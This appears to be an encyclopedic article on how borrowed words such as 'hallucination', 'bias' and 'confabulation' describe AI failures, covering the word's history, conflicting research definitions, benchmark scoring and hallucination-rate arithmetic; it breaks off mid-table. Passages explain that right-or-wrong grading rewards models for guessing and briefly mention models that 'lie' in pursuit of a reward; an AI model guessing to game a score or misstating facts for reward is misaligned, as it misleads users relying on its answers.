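# Borrowed words for AI failures and their effect on public reasoning about AI risk

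## What it means to borrow a word for a failure

Many of the words for AI failures come from other fields. "Hallucination" is a psychological term for perceiving something that is not there. "Bias" had a technical meaning in statistics before anyone applied it to software, and engineers used "black box" for a device they knew only by its inputs and outputs. People now apply these terms to spam filters, chatbots and programs that act on a user's behalf. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that each word now covers several failures with different causes, and that this leads officials, journalists and researchers to wrong conclusions. Others think speakers adjust and the words do little damage. The dispute matters for AI risk because a regulator or a hospital buying software often learns of a failure through a one-word description and may choose a remedy based on it.

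### Systems and their failures

"AI" is itself a loose word. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) lists protein shape prediction, chess programs, machine translation, face matching, and text and image generation among the word's uses, and warns that discussions without working definitions risk incoherence. Bender also holds that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Working definitions are useful even if one doubts that claim, and distinguishing three types of system is enough for discussing failure words.

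A classifier assigns an input to a category or gives it a score. An email spam filter, for example, labels each message "spam" or "not spam". A generative model produces new text, images or other content, and a language model is a generative model that produces text. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT runs on a language model. As *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) explains, the model ranks possible next pieces of text by probability, and the chatbot sometimes picks at random among the top candidates so that its prose varies as human prose does. An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions through tools. For example, an assistant with access to someone's mailbox and calendar could move a dentist's appointment and write to the practice about it.

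The boundaries between types of AI system are not sharp. For example, a company can use a chatbot, which is a generative model, to classify complaints.

A failure is an output or action that falls short of a stated standard. A full description of one has four parts: the standard, the output or action, the mechanism (the process inside or around the system that produced it) and the harm. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that a pharmacy is open until nine when it closes at six. The standard is factual accuracy, and the output is the sentence about nine o'clock. The model may have learned an old timetable from its training text, or found no timetable there and produced a typical closing time, or searched the web and read the page for a different branch. The user sees the same sentence in every case, but newer data would fix only the first problem and better search only the third. The harm varies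 independently of the mechanism. There is none if the user phones ahead, but there could be a great deal if the user needs insulin that night.

The parts can also be separated in the other two types of system. A spam filter that puts a job offer in the junk folder has sorted it wrongly, but the mechanism may be a strict threshold that an engineer chose on purpose, accepting some lost mail in exchange for less spam. An agent that cancels a dentist's appointment instead of moving it has done harm before anyone reads its output.

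Pantsar and Fabry give a more detailed account of the standards for chatbots. The makers of ChatGPT want its output to be grammatical, coherent, factually correct, and free of offence and discrimination, so it can make a mistake in any of these ways. To describe how factual mistakes arise, Pantsar and Fabry distinguish three words that people tend to use interchangeably. A "bug" is software not running as its programmers intended, an "error" is a more general flaw in development, and an "issue" is any problem in making or using software. They argue that a false answer from ChatGPT is rarely a bug, because the program runs as designed but its training has not picked up the patterns that a correct answer would need. Some of these mistakes look unavoidable in a system that works by general patterns, so they settle on "issue". Their argument is based on how such systems work, not on a count of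 actual mistakes, but it shows that an ordinary word can imply a mechanism, since someone who hears "bug" will expect a patch.

Few failure words describe all four parts. "False statement" describes the standard and the output but not the mechanism, while "bug" describes the mechanism and little else. A borrowed word may also describe a different part than it did in its original field. In psychology, "hallucination" refers to a kind of experience a person has, but when applied to a chatbot it usually refers to a kind of output.

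### What a metaphor carries over

The standard account of how this happens is *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* (Lakoff and Johnson, 1980), which argues that people understand abstract things largely through more concrete ones. A metaphor has a source domain, which supplies the words and their structure, and a target domain, which receives them. In "time is money", money is the source and time the target. Money is a limited resource and therefore valuable, so a person who thinks of time as money will also think of it as limited and valuable, and will speak of running out of it or wasting it. People can rely on these implications without anyone stating them.

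A borrowed word never carries over every feature of its source. English speakers treat ideas as plants (a seed, an offshoot), as food (half-digested, hard to swallow) and as money, and these pictures conflict, since plants grow and money does not. Lakoff and Johnson conclude that each metaphor hides more than it highlights and that no single one defines its target. So a word for an AI failure is not faulty merely because the machine lacks some features of the source. "Computer virus" is a useful expression even though the program has no protein coat. A borrowed word becomes a problem when people rely on a feature that the machine lacks.

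New sciences often lack words for their own phenomena and borrow them from neighbouring disciplines, a practice that Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, call "conceptual borrowing". A borrowed term tends to bring related terms with it. Once researchers had "machine learning", they also had "unlearning", and it became natural to ask whether machines learn as animals do. Floridi and Nobre say these associations can add value, confuse or mislead, depending on how the two disciplines relate. They think the associations mostly do harm in borrowing between AI and the sciences of the mind.

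The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised that worry in 1976, when he complained of "wishful mnemonics". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) applies his phrase to current terms that describe programs in words for human intelligence. Its example is again "learning". People can normally use what they have learned in a new setting, but getting machines to do so was hard enough to become its own subfield, called transfer learning.

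Pantsar and Fabry offer a way to tell which borrowed words work. They describe three ways a metaphor can fail to improve anyone's understanding of its target.

Pantsar and Fabry describe several ways a metaphor can fail. The source and the target may be too little alike. "Snakes are just big worms", for example, leaves out the important fact that a snake can kill. There may also be no workable way to match items in the source with items in the target. Some items can go unmatched, and one can match several, but there must be some mapping, and they know of no good one for "mathematics is poetry". Finally, the source may itself be unclear. "Life is hell" explains little, because religions describe hell in very different ways and most people know more about life than about hell. A metaphor can fail in several of these ways at once, and Pantsar and Fabry don't claim that their list is complete.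 They find that "hallucination" fails in all of these ways, and they reject two rival words as well.

The scheme is useful, but it leaves out the purpose of the comparison. Calling snakes "big worms" is a bad guide for a hiker but a tolerable one for a child who wants to know what shape a snake is. The similarity has to be in the respects that matter to a particular listener with a particular choice to make, so a metaphor might fail for a software engineer but serve a newspaper reader well enough.

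Pantsar and Fabry consider a related objection, that speakers use "hallucination" in a rough everyday sense, not a clinical one. They reply that experiments have found differences even over everyday notions such as "pain" and "lying", so people probably differ over "hallucination" too. This is a guess by analogy that they do not test.

There are four arguments against the objection that this is only a matter of words. First, rival authors attack each other's metaphors, so they evidently think the choice matters. Second, people understand new things partly through metaphors. Third, some users may take the words literally and credit a chatbot with perceptions or feelings. Fourth, people may over time lose sight of the difference between human and machine abilities. The first argument is evidence only of what scholars believe. The second depends on Lakoff and Johnson's theory of metaphor, whose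 critics object that it draws conclusions about thought mainly from evidence about language. The last two are predictions that only observation of readers and users can settle.

### One name, several things

A word can also mislead without being a metaphor, if people use it for different things. *Theory crisis* (Schönbrodt, 2025) quotes the psychologist Jack Block, who credited a Professor Aikins with having described, almost a century earlier, the "jingle fallacy", in which the unwary treat two quite different things as interchangeable because they share a label. In 1927 the statistician Truman Kelley described the converse, the "jangle fallacy", in which people think one thing is two because it has two names.

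*Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) gives examples from personality testing of one label covering different traits and of two labels covering the same trait. One questionnaire for "orderliness" asks people whether they do unexpected things, and another asks whether they can never find anything, so a spontaneous person with a tidy desk would get opposite results. "Grit" and "conscientiousness", on the other hand, can be measured with the same question about finishing what one begins. According to *Beyond redundancy* (Hartman, 2026), researchers have paid far more attention to the second problem because their usual statistics detect it easily. If two scales correlate almost perfectly, one of them is probably redundant. The same methods have difficulty detecting a shared label for things that differ in their core, scope or mechanism.

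The jingle fallacy is easy to commit in AI research. *Rigor in AI* (2025) lists "hallucination" among the field's contested constructs, meaning terms that have competing or even conflicting definitions and that authors often leave undefined. Two research groups could each publish a "hallucination rate" for their system and count different things. The shared name leads to a mistake only when a reader ranks the systems by comparing the percentages.

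A good deal of ambiguity is harmless for this reason. "Table" can mean a piece of furniture or rows of figures, and hardly anyone confuses them, since the rest of the sentence settles it. The ambiguity that matters is the kind that changes a conclusion. Consider this inference:

> This summary contains no hallucinations. Therefore it contains nothing false.

"Hallucination" is commonly used to mean either any false statement or a statement that the summarised document does not support. In the second sense, a summary with no hallucinations can still contain a false statement, because it may faithfully repeat a wrong date from the document. An editor who checked the summary against the document could truthfully report "no hallucinations", and a reader who took that to mean "no false statements" would stop checking dates.

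A reader can test whether an ambiguity matters by putting each meaning into the argument in turn. "The summary contains hallucinations, so someone should correct it before it goes out" holds up on either meaning, so the ambiguity does no harm there. The same word can still do harm in another decision.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) describes this kind of trouble with a word for success, "generalization". The word technically means performing well on test data after learning from training data, but it is also used more loosely to mean performing well on a different population or outside the laboratory. A system can do the first and not the second, and the paper warns that people who confuse the two overestimate what current systems can do. It calls such terms "suitcase words", a term from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, and counts "bias" among them.

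### The distortion claim

The claim that borrowed failure words distort public reasoning about AI risk has several parts, which need different kinds of evidence.

1. The words moved. People took terms from psychology, statistics and engineering and then passed them between classifiers, generative models and agents. Usage history can support this, with dated examples and the meaning each author gave the word. It would count against the claim if a word had arisen separately in its new setting, or had always covered both. Movement alone proves no harm. "Alcohol", as Floridi and Nobre recount, comes from an Arabic word for a fine metallic powder that people used as eyeliner, and chemists manage perfectly well with it.

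2. The words merged distinct failures. The evidence here is technical analysis: whether the failures under one name break the same standard and come from the same mechanism. Remedies are a good test. If a fix for one failure leaves another of the same name untouched, the name has probably merged two things. If one fix reduces them all, the shared name was justified.

3. People reason badly from the words. Experiments can give randomly chosen readers the same account of a failure with a different word in it and compare their judgments. Documents such as laws, rulings and news reports can show an argument that depends on a shift of meaning. Finding that readers judge alike whichever word they see, or that official texts define their terms and keep to them, would undermine this step. Each kind of evidence has a gap. An experiment may show that a word changes opinions without showing that it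 makes them worse, and a document may contain bad reasoning that its author would have produced in any vocabulary. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* describes talk of hallucination as misleading and potentially damaging, which is an assertion of this step and not evidence for it.

4. A finer typology would help. A typology is a scheme that sorts failures into kinds by stated criteria. To test this step, one would compare decisions: give two groups the same failures, one group with the existing words and one with the typology, and see which more often picks a remedy that works. The step fails if both do equally well, if people cannot apply the categories consistently, or if a plain sentence of description serves as well as the scheme.

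A person can accept some of these steps and reject others. Distinct failures may share a name without causing bad reasoning, if context makes clear which one is meant. A word that covers only one failure can still mislead by suggesting a mind behind it. And bad reasoning would not by itself show that more categories would help. The replacements that Pantsar and Fabry suggest, such as "factually incorrect" and "inaccurate", remove the mental metaphor but still do not distinguish a guess from an error caused by an outdated source.

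Replacing words is hard. Wulff and Mata describe a relabelling of personality measures that used 75% fewer constructs, but they think getting researchers to change their usage is harder than producing the new labels. In AI, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, tried the neutral name "Complex Information Processing". John McCarthy, who had coined "artificial intelligence", recalled that the new name failed because it did not identify the field, since everyone could say that their information was complex too.

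Floridi and Nobre think linguistic reform will probably achieve nothing, but they are hopeful because meanings improve as knowledge does. People still say "sunrise" without believing that the sun goes round the earth, and nobody takes "horsepower" literally, although James Watt derived it from the work of mining horses. The comparison with horsepower supports their optimism less than it seems to, because "hallucination" has no agreed measure. Watt fixed his unit at 33,000 pounds lifted one foot in one minute, so a buyer who knew nothing about horses could compare two engines.

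## Hallucination: the word's history and the failures it covers

Researchers used "hallucination" in computing long before chatbots, and they seem to have adopted it more than once. In *Why “Hallucination”?*, Pearson (2024) reviewed the early technical papers and found two separate lines of use. Researchers working on text used the word for a mistake, while those working on images used it for a useful technique.

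### Early uses in text and images

Pearson's oldest case is a 1982 report by John Tait on summarising English texts by computer. Tait criticised FRUMP, a program that analysed text by looking for content it expected, because it sometimes found matches that the wording did not support. He called this "the hallucination of matches". FRUMP was closer to a classifier than to a generative model, since its mistake was to fit a text to the wrong pattern. The effect was unwanted, and the standard for judging it was the input text.

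Tait also complained that FRUMP gave no sign of trouble. Tait thought it would probably be better for such a program to produce no analysis and report that it could not process the text. Researchers now ask much the same of chatbots.

In a 1985 thesis, Eric Mjolsness used "hallucination" to name an intended step in cleaning up fingerprint images so that machines could match them more easily. Mjolsness planned to build a neural network that turned random noise into clean, fingerprint-like patterns, which was the "hallucination" stage, and then to adjust it so that it turned a smudged real print into a similar clean one. The network was a generative model, and a good output looked like a fingerprint and stayed close to the print it started from.

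Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade did something similar with faces in "Hallucinating Faces", a 1999 paper they presented at a conference the following year. Their algorithm, also generative, turned a low-resolution picture of a face into a high-resolution one. It filled in the extra pixels from the general look of faces, and Baker and Kanade described them as "in effect, hallucinated". Users wanted these pixels, and the standard was a plausible sharp face. That is easier to achieve than a true likeness, since the added detail around the eyes may not match the person in the picture.

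In this image work, "hallucination" referred to all of the output, good and bad. Pearson thinks this sense would serve the public better than the current one, because a chatbot produces true and false sentences in the same way.

The early history complicates the first step of the distortion claim, that people passed the words from one type of system to another. Pearson found no direct citation of Mjolsness in Baker and Kanade's paper and reports no link from either to Tait, so several people seem to have chosen the same vivid word independently. The dates are also evidence against a popular suspicion that the AI industry coined the term to make its products seem mysterious. Ben Zimmer of The Wall Street Journal pointed to a 2015 blog post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, about models that made up plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs, and to a 2018 paper by researchers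 working with Google. Tait had used the word as a criticism more than thirty years before either, though companies may still have found it convenient later.

### From a supplied source to the whole world

Computer vision also adopted the unflattering sense of the word. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) describes its use in object detection, where a program identifies the things in a picture, and in captioning, where a program writes a sentence about the picture. In this work, a hallucination is an object that the program reports but the picture does not contain, or one that it places where such an object would normally be. Detectors are classifiers and captioners are generative models, but both make the same error, and in both it is judged against the picture. The word therefore spread from one type of system to another without grouping different failures together.

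Machine translation researchers took up the problem in 2017 and 2018. Neural translation systems, which are generative models, sometimes produced smooth sentences that had nothing to do with the original. Researchers judged the output against the sentence to be translated, and nobody wanted the effect, but they did not agree on how to describe it. Maleki and colleagues collected descriptions including "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate" and "abnormal and unrelated". The 2018 paper that Zimmer found raised the concern that even occasional hallucinations would make users lose trust in a system, or leave them falsely confident in a very wrong translation.

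In 2020 Joshua Maynez and colleagues studied programs that summarise articles, and distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. Suppose an article reports that a storm closed two schools. A summary with "three schools" contains an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the article. A summary that adds "the worst storm in a decade", which the article doesn't mention, contains an extrinsic one. Both are failures of faithfulness, meaning agreement with the source text. An extrinsic hallucination can therefore be true, since the storm may really have been the worst in a decade. Meng Cao, Yue Dong and Jackie Cheung titled a 2022 paper on such cases "Hallucinated but Factual!".

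Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, extended the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations to translation, dialogue, question answering and image description. They argued that the two types need different remedies, and that hallucinations are relatively easy to detect in summarisation and translation because there is a source to check against.

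ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, and its users mostly asked questions without supplying a document, so the standard became whether an answer was true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) quotes Merriam-Webster's 2023 definition of hallucination, "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm". By that definition, the unsupported remark about the storm is not a hallucination if it is true.

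The technical subcategories of hallucination have changed meaning too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality. That definition excludes a true statement added to a summary without support in the source, which researchers who study summaries would call extrinsic. Two specialists could therefore both use the term and still disagree about whether the same summary contains an error.

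### What researchers mean by it

Several groups have surveyed how researchers use the word. Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases for work published between January 2013 and 1 October 2023. Of the 3,753 records they found, 333 defined the term for language models, some only by citing another paper. The definitions were inconsistent, and some contradicted each other. The search had excluded face hallucination and similar uses from the start, so the disagreement is among people writing about language models. Hardly anyone outside computer science had defined the term before ChatGPT, and the search ended less than a year after its release, when researchers in many fields were encountering the problem for the first time.

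In *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (2024), Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues examined 103 papers on natural language processing (building software for human language) and surveyed about 170 practitioners. They also found no agreement. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), the audit found that the share of papers defining the word had fallen steadily since 2021 and that about 40% of the people surveyed preferred "fabrication".

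Kim and colleagues then did their own audit, covering 91 papers about text that had "hallucination" in the title and appeared at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. By their count, 40% of the papers meant any factual error, 35% meant a confident one, 21% meant text unfaithful to a given source and 4% meant output that contradicts itself. If a chatbot answers "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1931" when the right year is 1934, it has hallucinated by the most common definition but not by the second most common.

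*SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition to build hallucination detectors, collected human judgments and found that people also disagree about whether a particular example is a hallucination. The best detectors misclassified about one item in six, and performance on the ambiguous items was consistent with random guessing.

Kim and colleagues also found some evidence of problems beyond varied definitions. They surveyed 24 researchers who had been first authors on hallucination papers, and 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four reported having done so in their own work. Of the papers in the audit, 15% concluded that a model needed outside knowledge to fix its errors, but most of those had never checked whether rephrasing the question removed the errors. This could have led to elaborate remedies for problems with simple fixes. An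 audit of papers cannot establish whether the word "hallucination" or only haste is to blame.

### Four failures under one name

A chatbot can contradict a source it has been given. For example, a borrower might paste a public library's loan rules, which allow three renewals, into the chatbot on the library's website and ask for a short version. If the chatbot writes "two renewals", anyone can find the mistake by comparing the summary with the pasted text, which is the standard for judging it. More knowledge of the world would not help.

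Another visitor asks for the birthday of the library's first director. The date may have appeared once in the model's training text, in an obituary, or not at all, so the chatbot guesses a plausible day and month. The answer should be judged by whether it is true, and the remedy is for the chatbot to look the date up or decline to answer.

A chatbot asked whether people use only a tenth of their brains may say yes, because this false claim is common in its training text. Teaching the model to abstain when uncertain may do little, because it may not be uncertain about a claim it has seen so often. Kalai and colleagues classify such errors as "garbage in, garbage out" and note that later stages of training reduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

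Finally, someone asks in June when the library opens. The chatbot searches the library's site and gives the opening time from the Christmas timetable. It has misused retrieved text, like the chatbot that took a pharmacy's closing time from the wrong branch's page. Checking the answer against the page would not reveal the mistake, because the two match. The model would have to take the timetable's date into account.

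Remedies for these failures overlap. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which giving a model search tools reduced hallucinations, and search can help with both the obscure birthday and the myth about brains. But it does little to prevent a miscount or a misread document, and it can lead a model to report the wrong timetable. The word "hallucination" doesn't cover some other failures. For example, a summary can mislead by leaving out the fines for late books. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, treats such omissions alongside hallucinations when sorting the errors that programs make in turning data into text.

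Kim and colleagues tested remedies directly, though only for factual questions with no source document. They re-asked questions that a model had answered wrongly, using 30 rewordings, several sets of instructions and five settings for how randomly the model picks its words. If any version produced the right answer, they concluded that the model had access to the fact but had failed to use it, and called the error a "semantic illusion". If none did, they concluded that the knowledge was probably missing or out of reach, and called the error "confabulation". About 62% of the wrong answers were corrected in at least one version, and 36% never were.

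Seven methods that look for signs of uncertainty in the model corrected an average of about 30% of the recoverable errors and about 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about a fifth of the persistent errors, and the other groups of methods corrected very few.

By the test of remedies, this supports the second step of the distortion claim, that the one word covers at least two problems even among plain factual errors. The evidence is limited, because Kim and colleagues used trivia-style questions and two small models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 12 billion. As they acknowledge, the division also depends on how many rewordings of a question one tries, since one more might draw out the right answer. A single correct answer reached by luck is also enough to count a fact as accessible.

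When the instructions included the sentence "If uncertain, say: I don't know", the share of persistent errors fell from 36% to 4%, and most of the original errors became admissions of uncertainty. So the models had been guessing on many questions where they could have abstained.

### A cause that classifiers and language models share

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, explain why a language model has guesses to make. Their argument starts from a task they call "Is-It-Valid", in which a classifier labels each statement as valid or an error. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the training text, and half are errors picked at random from a large set of plausible statements.

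A language model can do this job as it stands, because it gives every statement a probability. Label a statement "valid" if its probability is above a fixed threshold and "error" if it is not. The threshold is one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for a model fresh from its first round of training on a large body of text:

> share of errors in what the model generates ≥ 2 × (share of test items it mislabels) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

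δ stands for miscalibration, the gap between the share of the training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. Kalai and colleagues compare it to the gap between the average chance of rain a weather forecaster gives and the share of days on which it rained. Standard training makes δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

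The bound follows from the two ways the classifier can go wrong. It can label an error "valid", which happens only when the model gives the error a probability above the threshold and so generates it correspondingly often. It can also label a valid statement "error" because the model gives it too little probability. Suppose 10% of the training text consists of valid statements that fall below the threshold. A calibrated model then puts about 10% of its own output below the threshold as well. Valid statements can account for very little of that output, since those below the threshold are few and each is improbable, so errors make up the rest. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of mistake affects only half of the test.

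When a model is asked for someone's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2 ÷ 364, or about half a percent. If the model, used as a classifier, mislabels 10% of the test items, then at least about 19.5% minus δ of its answers about birthdays will be wrong.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that was missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many such gaps there will be. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of the next sightings will probably be of new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some terms that shrink as the number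 of examples grows, so a 20% share guarantees only about 8% errors with a million examples and about 19% with a billion. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, and large models seldom get it wrong.

Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version in 2023 that left out questions and the option of abstaining. They showed that a good predictor of text must produce falsehoods even if its training data contain none.

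Not every system has to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. But it would be bad at imitating human text, which is the goal of the first stage of training.

Their result counts against a simple version of the distortion claim's second step, which holds that the failures of classifiers and generative models have nothing in common. A spam filter mislabels a message when its training examples show no clear pattern, include too few cases, or follow a pattern too complex for the filter to represent. A chatbot states false birthdays for the same statistical reasons, and the inequality relates the two error rates. Someone who warns that generated falsehoods are unlike any fault in older software is overstating the difference.

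But the theorem cannot show that all hallucinations are one failure, because it holds for any set of outputs counted as errors, including spelling mistakes. It gives the same kind of bound for errors whose causes need different remedies. One example in the paper is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells words out step by step before answering, counts letters reliably. The task is hard partly because such models take in text as chunks of several letters. More training examples are the obvious remedy when a model doesn't know someone's birthday, but they would be an indirect way to fix miscounted letters.

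### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers train models further after the first stage, partly to remove false statements. Kalai and colleagues think some survive because of how benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-365 chance of guessing a birthday correctly would score 1/365 of a point on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

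They propose that the instructions should state a confidence target, for example "answer only if you are more than 90% confident", along with a matching penalty. If the target is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. A target of 50% gives a penalty of one point and a target of 90% gives a penalty of nine. The expected score for answering is the chance of being right, minus the chance of being wrong times the penalty, and "I don't know" always scores zero:

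| Chance of being right | No penalty | One-point penalty | Nine-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, answering beats abstaining in every row, but with a nine-point penalty it does so only when the model's confidence is very high. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also penalized wrong answers.

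Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, used a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance could score below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. They conclude that a few dedicated hallucination tests cannot outweigh the mainstream benchmarks, which should themselves change. Their mathematics shows what a model should do to get the best score, but not how far developers shape their models to these tests, so the claim that grading is the main reason hallucinations persist is a plausible inference from incentives. The argument also applies to models with search tools, since right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

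"Hallucination" suggests a malfunction, but a model that guesses on a test with no penalty for wrong answers is doing what the test rewards.

### What a hallucination rate counts

Once people agree to count the false answers, they still have to choose what to divide by. Suppose two models each face 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Abstained | 20 | 50 |
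| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 29% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 25% | 40% |

Both models make 20 false statements, so their rates of false statements are equal as a share of all questions. As a share of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, B's rate is much lower, because B abstained on 50 of its 70 and A on only 20 of its 40. As a share of answers given, B's rate is higher. All three rates are correct. The second is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model abstains when it doesn't know the answer. The third is useful to a user who already has an answer and wants to know whether to trust it, and for that user A is the better model.

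The middle figure can also rise when a model improves. If A learned ten facts on which it used to abstain, it would have 70 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 10 abstentions. Its rate would rise from 50% to 67%, even though it made no new false statements.

In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the testing firm Artificial Analysis put 6,000 questions to leading models, on subjects from law to software engineering. A right answer scored one point, a wrong answer minus one and an abstention zero. This matches the 50% confidence target in Kalai and colleagues' scheme, though the firm arrived at it separately to penalise guessing. At the launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

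In October 2026 the firm moved to a new version of the test, with 3,000 questions according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and unattempted questions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and its Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, both at high effort. Effort is a setting for how much computing a model uses on a question. The firm's October post "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1" gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and its November post "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index" gave 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

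When GPT-6.2 Astra did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time. A reader could easily misread this figure as meaning that the model is wrong more often than it is right. To work out how often it makes false statements, one also needs to know how often it is right.

For some models the published figures are enough to work that out, because the firm also reports a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. For Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, the net scores of 48 and 54 together with the hallucination rates give the rest:

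| | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

The percentages come from rounded inputs and may be off by a point or two, and Fable's rate by more. In this group the most knowledgeable model also makes the most false statements. Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer right answers than Opus 5.5 but makes about a quarter as many false statements. The reversal in the example of A and B does not happen here, because Carbon has the fewest wrong answers both per question and per answer given. The 4% for Gemini 4 Argon is harder to interpret without its accuracy, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

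Comparisons over time need the same care. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra hallucinated half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, because the rate had fallen from 92% to 51%. The claim holds up because the firm also said that accuracy had not suffered, and with at least as many right answers, that drop means at least 45% fewer wrong ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% doesn't show that it had slipped back, because the firm had since removed the questions that most models had mastered. Removing a question that a model got right leaves its hallucination rate unchanged, because the denominator excludes right answers, but removing one it got wrong changes the rate. A model with a higher rate can also make fewer false statements if it knows more.

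The rate also combines errors with different causes. Artificial Analysis presents it as a measure of how often a model guesses when it lacks the knowledge, and guessing probably does account for much of it. But the rate counts every wrong answer, so repeating a myth learned from training text raises it as much as inventing a birthday.

The firm also uses the word for a different standard. In another of its tests, built with the legal software company Harvey, models complete legal tasks and graders check each finished document for hallucinations against the task's source files. A model could be marked down for a true statement of law that the files do not support, and could pass with a false one copied from them.

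## Confabulation, bullshit and other proposed replacements

Most people who want to replace "hallucination" object that the word describes faulty perception and a chatbot perceives nothing, so they propose a word they think fits better. To answer the second step of the distortion claim, though, the replacement would also have to give different names to failures with different causes.

### Three meanings of confabulation

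In medicine, confabulation means telling a false story, typically to fill a gap in memory, without meaning to deceive. A man with dementia might describe his morning at an office he left thirty years ago and believe what he says. Specialists disagree about how far the term extends. Pantsar and Fabry report that some also apply it to young children, hypnotised adults and healthy volunteers in experiments on decision-making.

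Benj Edwards of the technology site Ars Technica argued for the word "confabulation" in 2023. He said that a chatbot fills gaps in its data with plausible words, without intending to deceive, much as a person does when memory fails. Edwards admitted that the comparison was imperfect, and Pantsar and Fabry argue that a chatbot, unlike a person who confabulates, has no personal experiences to misremember.

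Gap-filling also describes only some of the failures. A chatbot that guesses the birthday of a library's first director is filling a gap, but one that repeats the myth that people use a tenth of their brains is reproducing its training text, and one that misreports loan rules it has just received already had the information. The US standards agency NIST nevertheless adopted "confabulation" in 2024 for confidently stated false content in general, so the official use of the word covers all three cases.

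Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define confabulation much more narrowly, as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that sets a model's random choices of words). Given identical instructions, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. They exclude errors that a model repeats because it learned them from bad data, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They consider it unhelpful to call all of these hallucinations.

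Yarin Gal of Oxford is also an author of the 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues, but that paper defines confabulation in nearly the opposite way, as only those errors that persist through rewording and resampling. The sotorasib error is therefore a clear example of confabulation under the 2024 definition but does not qualify under the 2026 one, because the model sometimes gets it right. A myth that the model repeats every time, however the question is worded, fits only the newer definition.

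### How semantic entropy works

Farquhar and colleagues chose their definition partly because it comes with a way to detect such errors. The three-step method uses semantic entropy, which measures how widely answers spread over different meanings.

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers for sentence-length replies.
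2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges. "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" go into one group.
3. Work out how likely each meaning is, and compute the entropy of those probabilities.

Suppose someone asks when a library opened. The simplest version of the method counts answers:

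| Meaning | Number of answers out of ten | Share *p* | −*p* × ln *p* |
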